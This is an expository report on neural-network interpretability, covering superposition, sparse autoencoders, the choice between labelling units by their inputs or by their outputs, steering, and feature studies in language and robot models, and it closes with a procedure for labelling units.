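### From curve detectors to polysemantic units

Early results suggested that many units were feature detectors. A 2014 study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of AlexNet respond to edges and the later layers to increasingly complex patterns (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Nick Cammarata and colleagues later studied units that respond to curves at particular orientations in InceptionV1, another network that labels photographs. They understood some of the network's circuits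 well enough to rebuild them by hand (as noted in Black, Sharkey and colleagues, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, 2022).

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported units that resemble concept cells in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", much as the Halle Berry unit responded to her face and her name.

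But many units respond to things with no obvious connection. Black and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds most strongly to images of dog noses and metal poles. A unit in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The things a polysemantic unit responds to might share a property that people haven't noticed, but these units are so common in language models that many researchers have stopped treating the single unit as the natural thing to label.

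### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. If most features are absent most of the time, a network can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

To test the idea, they trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

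A simplified version shows what this costs. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours:

| Feature | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The activation h is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, the network projects h onto that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces a negative result with zero. When only feature 1 is present, h = (1, 0). Its projection is 1 on direction 1, 0.31 on directions 2 and 5, and −0.81 on directions 3 and 4. The two values of 0.31 are interference, since features 2 and 5 are absent, and subtracting 0.31 removes them.

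| Features present | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent. Such errors matter less when features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in 81 percent of cases. That falls to 8 percent if each is present 10 percent of the time, and to 0.1 percent if each is present 1 percent of the time. Storing rare features this way therefore causes few errors. Larger networks also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

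Unit B in the example is polysemantic, with a positive activation for both features 2 and 3. But its axis has no special role in this network, because the threshold comes only after the read-out, and rotating the whole pentagon would not change the output. The axes of a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, have no special role either. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues argue that giving units their own thresholds encourages features to line up with single units, while superposition works against this. This alignment would explain why rotating a layer made its directions harder to label.

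The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in large language models. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic units are weak evidence for it. Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that such units can arise even when a network has enough units to give every feature its own.

### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

If features are directions in superposition, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It computes

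z = max(0, Wh + b),

where each entry of z says how strongly one direction is present, and then rebuilds the activation as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the average of

|h − Dz|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

This is close to Olshausen and Field's objective for photographs, with a network's activations in place of image patches. The main difference is that they searched for the best amounts for each patch, while a sparse autoencoder computes them in one step. Each column of D usually has length 1. Otherwise, training could make every zᵢ ten times smaller and every column ten times longer, which would cut the penalty without making the code sparser.

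The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose h consists of exactly one feature direction, with strength 1. The objective is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives z = 0.9. Newer versions avoid this, for example by keeping only the k largest entries of z instead of penalising their size.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Later work extracted millions of features from much larger models. Many of these features are easier to label than single units, and changing some of them changes the model's output.

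But even a perfect set of directions may not give a correct description of each activation. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together produce h = (0.19, 0.59), which feature 2 also produces alone in the amount 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the true description and 0.62λ for the false one, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the false one. Barez and colleagues explain that dictionary methods reliably recover the true features when the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, but that the directions in large language models probably overlap too much.

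The objective also assumes that each zᵢ is a ramp along a direction in activation space. This report asks whether a bump would describe the activations better, and we can't use a standard sparse autoencoder to find out.

### Combinations in networks and in visual cortex

Klindt and colleagues used k-means to look for interpretable directions. They ran images through an early layer of a network called ResNet50, clustered the images by their activation patterns across 256 units, and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. They then used another vision network to score every unit and direction by how similar its five most activating images were. The cluster directions scored higher than single units and directions from principal component analysis and a small sparse autoencoder.

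They found that combinations had the same advantage over single units in recordings from the brain. One set of recordings, from Vinken and colleagues' study of face cells, contained the responses of 449 sites in macaque IT to 1,379 images. Some combinations of sites responded most to faces, others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. Combinations also had this advantage over single neurons in the face patch AM and over single voxels in human fMRI scans.

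The automatic score matched people's choices reasonably well only in the early layers of ResNet50, so it is less reliable evidence about abstract features. More seriously, Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and cluster directions even in untrained networks. A network with random weights still tends to give similar images similar activations, so k-means will find directions whose top images look alike. The result shows that some combinations of neurons are easier for people to interpret than single neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain or the network stores features in superposition.

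### When a cluster is also a direction

Klindt and colleagues found clusters and then treated their centres as directions. The lengths of the activations determine whether this makes a difference. As with bumps and ramps in neurons, if every activation h has the same length, ranking inputs by their closeness to a centre c gives the same order as ranking them by c·h, and so by their projection onto the direction of c.

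Take a centre at c = (3, 4) and four activations of length 5, then add one of length 10:

| Activation | Length | c·h | Squared distance from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 50 | 25 |

Among the first four activations, the one nearest the centre always has the largest projection. The last activation has the largest projection overall but is furthest from the centre. Most language models rescale activations to a roughly standard size before each layer processes them, so later layers receive activations of nearly fixed length. When the length is fixed, a direction with a high threshold selects a round patch of activations, which is what one would expect a cluster to look like.

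Directions and clusters still differ in how they handle combinations. Suppose an input can have any combination of ten independent properties. Ten directions can describe every combination, because several can be active at once. A method that assigns each input to one cluster needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters to do the same. Clusters suit a network better if most combinations never occur.

One experiment applied k-means to activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after rescaling them to the same length. It started with 64 clusters and split them repeatedly to get 2,048. Some clusters contained place names or drug codes, and others contained the word "in" used in a particular way, such as after a verb. Another language model was then given 20 snippets of text from one cluster and 20 from different clusters, and had to identify the matching set. It was right about 97 percent of the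 time for clusters and 79 percent for features from a sparse autoencoder.

The comparison favours the clusters, because the judge saw only the 20 best snippets for each cluster or feature. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its 20 snippets were the top 0.01 percent. Each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features had about 39 candidates, so its 20 were roughly the top half and included many weak examples. The test also measured only whether the snippets had something in common. It didn't check for gaps between the clusters, and k-means produces clusters whether or not there are gaps. Because all the activations had the same length, the result couldn't show that clusters describe the model better than directions do.

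### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine the two descriptions. They model each activation as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that apply only within that region, and z gives the position along them. They fitted up to 32,000 regions to activations from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separated different uses of the word. Others were broad, such as one for films, whose directions separated genres. A general concept such as emotion covered several neighbouring regions.

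In most of the researchers' tests, pushing an activation towards a region's centre controlled the model's output better than using sparse autoencoder features. This suggests that position in activation space matters as well as direction. The result doesn't prove the regions are natural units, because the method divides the space into however many regions the researchers choose. When they allowed more regions, the regions became narrower.

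Black and colleagues use the network itself to divide its inputs into regions. In a layer of units with thresholds, each unit is either on or off for a given input. All the inputs that turn on the same units form a region with flat sides, called a polytope, and within it the network is a weighted sum plus a constant. Suppose one unit computes max(0, x − 1) and another computes max(0, y − 1). They divide the plane into four polytopes. At (0.8, 1.5), only the second unit is on. Doubling the input to (1.6, 3) keeps its direction the same but turns on the first unit as well, which puts the input in a different polytope. In InceptionV1, scaling up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar made the network label it a cheetah.

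If meaning depends only on direction, scaling should change how strongly a feature is present but not which feature it is. Black and colleagues therefore propose that groups of neighbouring polytopes, rather than directions, carry meaning. They tested three predictions:

- **Small regions should have one meaning each.** Most clusters of activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did, including clusters for DNA strings and for particular emotional states. But directions found by a standard method also seemed to have mostly one meaning, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions.
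- **More boundaries should lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class.** This was true after allowing for distance. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.
- **As an activation grows, the network's label should change where boundaries are dense.** This was only partly right. Labels often changed in places with few boundaries.

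A large network has an extremely large number of polytopes, and nobody has a simple way to describe what they do. Black and colleagues say they are not sure the gain in accuracy is worth this difficulty.

### Features that lie on a curve

Some features fit neither a single direction nor a set of separate clusters. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Suppose day d, counting from Monday as 0, lies at

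(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

If the days of the week are arranged on a circle, moving forward three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. The direction towards Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish those two. Seven clusters would separate all the days but leave out the order that makes the circle useful for calculation.

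A sparse autoencoder might describe this circle with seven features, one for each day. Each would look like a separate detector, with a response that peaks at its own day and falls off on both sides. As with the motor neurons that prefer one direction of reach, each response would peak because it rises steadily along one direction and the points lie on a circle. A researcher who labelled the seven features one at a time could easily miss that together they describe one circle.

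### Does every concept have a direction?

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The weak version is that some concepts have a direction. There is good evidence for this, including every direction that researchers have used to change a model's behaviour. The strong version is that directions are the best description of every concept. Curved features are evidence against it, and there are more basic reasons to doubt it.

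A network may be able to do something without having any part that represents it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that small sets of units do arithmetic with rules of thumb, such as detecting whether a number falls within a certain range. Each unit has a simple label, and its activation plotted against the number forms a bump. But if enough of these partial rules together give the right sum, the network needs no unit or direction for addition, and it would be a mistake to look for one.

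Other directions may have a clear function inside the network but no meaning outside it. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated an internal step. A single direction could encode that count, but the inputs that activate it most might have nothing in common. The direction would then look meaningless to someone who examined only those inputs, and they would have to trace the calculation to learn what it does.

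It is also unclear when a list of features would be complete. "Dog" could be one feature, or each breed could have its own. A large enough autoencoder could give every training input its own feature and reconstruct each input from that feature alone, but these features would explain nothing about how the network works.

Directions can still be useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents a particular concept, and who may well find a direction for it. The doubts matter more for anyone who hopes to understand a model by listing all its features, because the list may leave out some of what the model does.

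### Known failures of sparse autoencoders

Several problems with sparse autoencoders follow from their training objective. One is **feature absorption**, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which doesn't activate on "short" because that word has its own feature.

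Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles, each with length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features describe it with amounts of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ, while a single merged direction describes it with an amount of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the merged direction. The general feature then looks like a detector of words that start with S, but it misses some, such as "short", and its top examples would never show these exceptions.

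**Feature splitting** occurs when a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. This can help, for instance when a feature for "bank" splits into one for river banks and one for investment banks. It also makes the number of features depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. Some features duplicate others, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50 percent of features almost never activate.

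The most serious failure is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, but rare ones often do not. A feature that depends on the starting point may still be a useful summary, but it is hard to argue that the network is built from it. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one of several possible approximate descriptions, and intervening on them to check whether the network uses them.

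### Single units reconsidered

These failures have led some researchers back to single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that about 100 units were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Explanations based on units were as sparse as those based on autoencoder features, and did not need a second network.

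Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined why in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, using a few features at a time. The paper compared the features of 13 transcoders with the units of the layers they imitate, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Some features had nearly the same input and output weights as one particular unit, so the transcoder had in effect relearned that unit. These "neuron features" were a minority of each transcoder's features, but they accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers.

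Each unit in these models computes two weighted sums of its input, u and g, and its activation is roughly their product when g is large and positive. The product can be strongly positive for one input direction and strongly negative for another, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each unit as two features, one for each sign. A researcher who looked at both signs together could mistake such a unit for a polysemantic one.

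They also argue that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the layer. Their figures support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. With about 32,000 features, 78 percent of those that reappeared when training began from a different random start were neuron features. With a million, only 48 percent were, so more than half of the features that reappeared matched no single unit.

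Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they tested only the inputs that activated a unit most. When they sampled inputs from a unit's whole activation range, units were clearly harder to interpret than transcoder features, because a unit's weaker activations fell into several groups with different meanings. This is a problem for labels based on top examples, since a network uses moderate activations too.

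Transcoder features were also much better than units at detecting specific combinations of words. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature and the unit that best predicted the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most. The feature's text contained the phrase in about 76 percent of cases, and the unit's text in almost none. Superposition predicts this, since there are far more phrases than units and any one phrase is rare. In Gemma 4 26B, a model with many more units, the figure for units rose to 20 percent.

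On current evidence, single units are a reasonable starting point in the later layers of a language model, if researchers interpret positive and negative activations separately and don't rely on a unit's label for weak activations. Early layers and very specific features are more likely to require combinations of units. None of these methods tests the sensorimotor cluster account, because they group activations without measuring whether the inputs, the model's outputs and what follows those outputs form recurring situations.

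## Should a unit be read by what activates it or by what it causes?

Most labels for units come from the inputs that activate them. But a unit also changes what the network does next, and two units that respond to the same inputs can have opposite effects. A unit could even have no effect at all, like deCharms and Zador's imaginary neuron, which has a normal tuning curve but no axon.

### Input weights and output weights

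Modern language models are transformers. They read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keep a residual stream for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token's stream separately. A unit in a feed-forward layer has input weights k, which set how strongly it responds, and output weights v, which set what it adds to the residual stream. If x is the list of numbers that the layer receives, the layer adds

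FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ,

where f is a simple function such as max(0, ·). Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compare this to looking things up in a memory. They call kᵢ a key, because it matches certain texts, and vᵢ a value, because it favours certain next words.

Suppose a model has read "the bees and wasps resemble" and has three candidates for the next word. The residual stream holds two numbers, x = (1, 1). A word's score is the dot product of the stream and the word's direction, which is (1, 0) for "each", (0, 1) for "the" and (0.5, 0.5) for "flies". Its probability is proportional to exp(score). A unit with input weights k = (1, 1) has an activation of 2. If its output weights are v = (0.5, −0.5), it adds (1, −1) to the stream, which becomes (2, 0).

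| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each | 1 | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| the | 1 | 33% | 0 | 9% |
| flies | 1 | 33% | 1 | 24% |

A unit with the same k but with v = (−0.5, 0.5) would raise "the" to 67 percent instead. The same texts activate both units, so a researcher who looked only at those texts would give them the same label.

Geva and colleagues examined both sets of weights in a 16-layer model. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 units and found at least one recurring pattern for every unit. In the lower layers, a unit's passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

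The researchers then found the word that each unit's output weights promoted most, and checked whether it was the next word in the passage that activated the unit most. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guessing. In one of the best cases, a unit in layer 15 promoted "each", and "each" came next in 68 percent of the 50 passages that activated it most.

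A typical passage activated hundreds of the 4,096 units in a layer. In most cases, the word that the layer promoted most was not the top word of any single unit. A unit therefore usually adjusts the prediction only slightly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these units are almost as easy to interpret as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

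### Odd features as adjustments to the prediction

The sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* found hundreds of features for the word "the". One of them activates on "the" mainly in writing about materials science. That seems a strange category for a network to detect, but the feature's effect is easier to understand. It raises the probability of words such as "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering", which often follow "the" in physics papers. The feature also seems to activate sometimes on "each" and "with" in similar texts. This makes sense if the feature's role is to make those physics words more likely, since they can follow "each" and "with" too.

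Training gives a reason to expect this. Let the error be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word, and let g list how fast the error grows as each number in the layer's output increases. For an active unit with f = max(0, ·), a training step changes the input weights by

k ← k − η(g·v)x.

If adding more of v would reduce the error, g·v is negative and training moves k towards x, so the unit responds more strongly to similar texts. In the bee example, once the unit has made its adjustment, g·v is about −0.21 if the next word is "each" and about 0.79 if it is "the". Training therefore tunes the unit to texts in which its output is useful. Agüera y Arcas's example of the usher makes a similar point about neurons. But training also changes v, so a unit's effect is no more fundamental than its inputs.

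This way of reading features works best close to the output. The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* has a single layer, so a feature acts almost directly on the scores of the next words. In a deep network, an early unit may matter mainly because of how it changes later units, in which case the words it promotes directly are a poor guide to its role. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not use the same code as the output, which would explain why the values of units in those layers so rarely matched the next word.

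### Testing descriptions on inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how much a description based on inputs reveals about effects. They studied thousands of units and autoencoder features in four language models. Another language model wrote descriptions of them from three kinds of evidence:

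- the texts that activated the feature most
- the tokens that its output weights promoted or suppressed most
- the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the second five. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that fitted the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

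Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined the kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. The best descriptions passed the output test only about 66 percent of the time for features of the residual stream, and 45 to 50 percent for the feed-forward layers. The researchers describe this test as fairly noisy, so some descriptions may have failed it despite being accurate.

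Interpreting a feature can require knowing both what activates it and what it causes. One feature activated on texts about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words related to war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For 23 features they described different parts of a larger whole, and for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input description. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it may understate how often the two kinds disagree.

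Output weights can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature when nothing in their collection of texts does. Researchers call such a feature "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and built new prompts from the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed. They activated 62 percent of the dead features in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in the feed-forward layers, mostly with single-token prompts.

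### Features that detect and features that steer

Researchers steer a model by amplifying a feature so that the model writes more about some concept. They usually choose the feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this practice with 100 autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's output weights promoted most. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, they amplified the feature once after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured the increase in

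(1 − rank/size of vocabulary) × probability

for the highest-ranked token on the list.

Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. A feature in layer 8 activated on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about a girl's messy hair.

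When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in a short generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. They also tested the features on AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well steered text expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. They report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results for autoencoders, but their unfiltered features already scored higher than those results. Filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the published results.

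The input score is also a poor measure of whether a feature detects anything. A feature that activates on "trade" and promotes "war" would score zero, because the word it responds to is not the word it promotes. This definition is part of the reason few features have two high scores, since the same word seldom occurs twice in a row. Some of the exceptions activated on one word and promoted the word that usually follows it, such as a feature for "contact" that made the model write "lenses".

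The steering results are more informative than the two categories. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it. In *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, Clancy (2023) suggested sorting units by how close to linear their responses are, but did not test the idea.

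### Words that a model is ready to say

A representation may affect a model's output much later, or only if somebody asks the right question. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a way to find such representations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

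J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final the activation at the last layer. Multiplying h by J and then by the model's output weights gives a list of the words that h tends to make more likely. Averaging matters because, in a single text, an activation's effect also depends on what the model is doing at that moment.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" in the middle layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. In the last few layers, which the researchers call the "motor" regime, it showed the next piece of the sentence instead.

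They also split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the representation's variance. When the model had silently chosen an item, such as a sport, swapping this part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. Some effect on the model's answers was expected, because the method selects directions by their effect on words, but a difference this large is strong evidence that a small part of the representation controls what the model reports.

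The lens can miss information a model is using. When the researchers asked for the next word of a story set in the past, the model chose suitable words, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when they asked about the tense of the same story.

Labels based only on effects also have a problem, because a unit's effects can depend on the question. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in this readable part, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. "France" would therefore be a better label than "promotes 'Paris'", because it would help to predict all three answers. A label for what a unit represents can be shorter and more useful than a list of its effects, if researchers have checked some of those effects.

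### Does a language model have a sensorimotor space?

Applying the sensorimotor cluster account to a language model requires deciding what counts as sensing and acting. In the notation z = (s, a, s′), s could be the text the model has read, a could be the token or command it writes, and s′ could be the text it reads next.

The definition of a sensorimotor cluster requires an agent that senses and acts, but not one with limbs, so it fits a model best when the model uses tools. A coding agent might run a program, read an error message about a missing package, install the package and run the program again. Some commands and results often occur together, and the results depend on a computer outside the model. If developers train the agent by rewarding successful work, the consequences of its own commands also shape its weights.

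But most of a language model's training resembles the experience of the passive kitten in Held and Hein's experiment. The model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, and the text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts. When the model later writes without tools, s′ is s with the token a added at the end. Its output becomes its input, but nothing outside the model responds. It also has no muscles, sense of posture or bodily needs, which matter in many theories that start from action.

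An animal's brain has motor commands that can help it distinguish its own movements from other changes in what it senses. A transformer computes its activations from its input text, so a given text produces the same activations whether the model wrote it or somebody pasted it in. A language model therefore has only indirect evidence of whether it wrote a text, such as markers that show whose turn it is, or how unlikely it would have been to write those words. It may use such evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of a model's answer themselves and made it go against the model's preferences, they found the word "BUT" in the lens.

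Two experiments could make the question more concrete. To learn whether a unit depends on commands and results together, researchers could vary an agent's commands and the results independently, then test whether the result the unit prefers changes with the command. To learn whether acting matters for learning, they could train one model on its own tool use and a second only to predict the first model's transcripts. Both would read the same text, but only the first would control what happened.

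### Networks that control a body

The actions are clearer in networks trained to move. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Ulisse Mini and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that steers a simulated mouse towards a piece of cheese. Eleven of its channels, or grids of units, tracked the cheese's position, and changing their activity partly redirected the mouse. These channels are therefore best described as stimulus detectors with a known effect on action.

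In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviors* (2024), Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated rat's body copy the recorded movements of real rats. The network receives the body's present state (s) and the movement it should make (the desired s′), and produces the motor commands (a). The network's activity predicted the firing of neurons in the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum better than measurements of the rats' movements did.

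This is good evidence that these areas do more than signal features of a movement. It also gives some support to the sensorimotor account, because the network's calculation connects all three parts of sensorimotor space. But it does not show that single units or neurons peak at particular combinations, since a network can connect s, a and s′ without any bump tuning.

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labelled feed-forward units in two such models by the tokens their output weights promoted. These included tokens for robot movements in every layer, most often in the last. Many other units still promoted groups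 of related words, although the trained models output only movements.

Häon and colleagues then selected sets of 10 or 20 units that promoted words related to either "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed level. In simulation, the robot's hand moved about 28 percent further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm, the "slow" units produced the slowest movements and units for "low" produced the lowest ones, but units for "fast" and "high" made little difference. Random units also had little effect, which suggests that the results depended on which words the units promoted.

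The words a unit promotes can help predict its effect on a robot's movements, even though training gave no feedback about the results of those movements. Häon and colleagues grouped units by their output words, so the experiment does not show which sights activate the units or whether the units respond to combinations of sight and action. The researchers also warn that one group can contain units with different effects, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

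### Is the robot following the object or the place?

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, point out that a robot's training often ties an object to a place. If the soup can always stood in the same spot, a feature that seems to signal the can may instead signal the spot. They cite a benchmark in which the success rate of a model called π0.5 fell to 38 percent at most when objects were moved slightly, and its predecessor's fell to zero.

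To see what a model's activations specify, the researchers recorded them during task A. They then inserted these activations into the part of the model that generates movements, while the robot saw the scene and had the instruction for task B. π0.5 followed the path of task A 99.6 percent of the time. If the activations had meant something like "pick up the cup", the robot might have reached for a cup in the new scene. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the original block 10 to 15 centimetres away. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on empty air or another block.

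The researchers conclude that the activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates. That is probably right for the layers they changed, but those layers are close to the output. Replacing activations there is rather like replaying recorded commands to the muscles, so the result is little evidence about earlier layers. The effect was also much weaker in two of the other models, which followed the path of task A only 52 and 57 percent of the time.

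On tasks where the instruction specified the goal, giving π0.5 an empty instruction cut its success rate from 90 percent to 6 percent. Inserting activations from the earlier part of the model, which processes images and text, raised the rate to 80 percent. The earlier part therefore carries much of the information about which task to do, while the later part generates the movement. This division resembles the shift from shape to grip in the monkey's grasping circuit.

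How much a model depends on the instruction varies with the scene. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96 percent of the time without any instruction on one set of tasks where the scene revealed the goal, but only 12 percent on another set where it did not. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses similar interventions to find where two robot models process changes in wording.

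These robot studies found signals about the task and about movement, but they provide little evidence of single units that respond to a particular sight and action together. Most interventions changed whole layers or groups of units. A model that fails when an object moves may have learned a narrow combination of scene and movement, but that combination could be spread over the whole network.

### A procedure for labelling a unit

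The results from language models and robots suggest four steps:

1. **Find the inputs.** Sample inputs from the unit's whole range of activations, with positive and negative values kept separate, and describe what they share. Include inputs that nearly fit the description but don't activate the unit.
2. **Find the likely effects.** List the words or movements that the output weights promote. For a unit in an early layer, also check which later units its output affects.
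3. **Intervene.** Silence the unit in cases where it is normally active, and amplify it in cases where it is not. Change random units by the same amount for comparison. If silencing has no effect, another unit may have compensated. If only a very large increase has an effect, the network may be in a state that never occurs in normal use.
4. **Test new cases.** Write the label down, use it to predict activations and effects in cases that played no part in choosing it, and then check. Choose cases in which rival labels make different predictions.

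Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature for business competition and war can illustrate the last step. Three labels seem reasonable, and they predict different activations for these hypothetical texts:

| Text so far | Detects business rivalry | Active whenever "war" is likely next | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airlines cut fares again and began a price | High | High | High |
| The airlines cut fares again on | High | Low | Low |
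| He was born just after the Second World | Low | High | Low |

The label should also predict the effects of interventions. If the feature promotes "war", silencing the feature should make that word less likely in the first text, and amplifying the feature should make the word more likely in the second.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still fail these tests. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over the 50 movement tokens that π0.5 produces at a time. The autoencoders captured more than 95 percent of the variance, but when the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, its success rate fell from 90 percent to 3 percent. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

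Knowing the correct answer in advance also helps. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts with features the researchers chose, so they can compare both the readings and the effects of interventions with known values. With a robot, they could place a red block in many positions and have the arm approach each position in several ways. A unit that signals the block should respond wherever the block is, and a motor unit should follow the movement whether or not a block is there. A unit that encodes a sensorimotor cluster should respond most to a particular combination of block and approach, and less when either changes.
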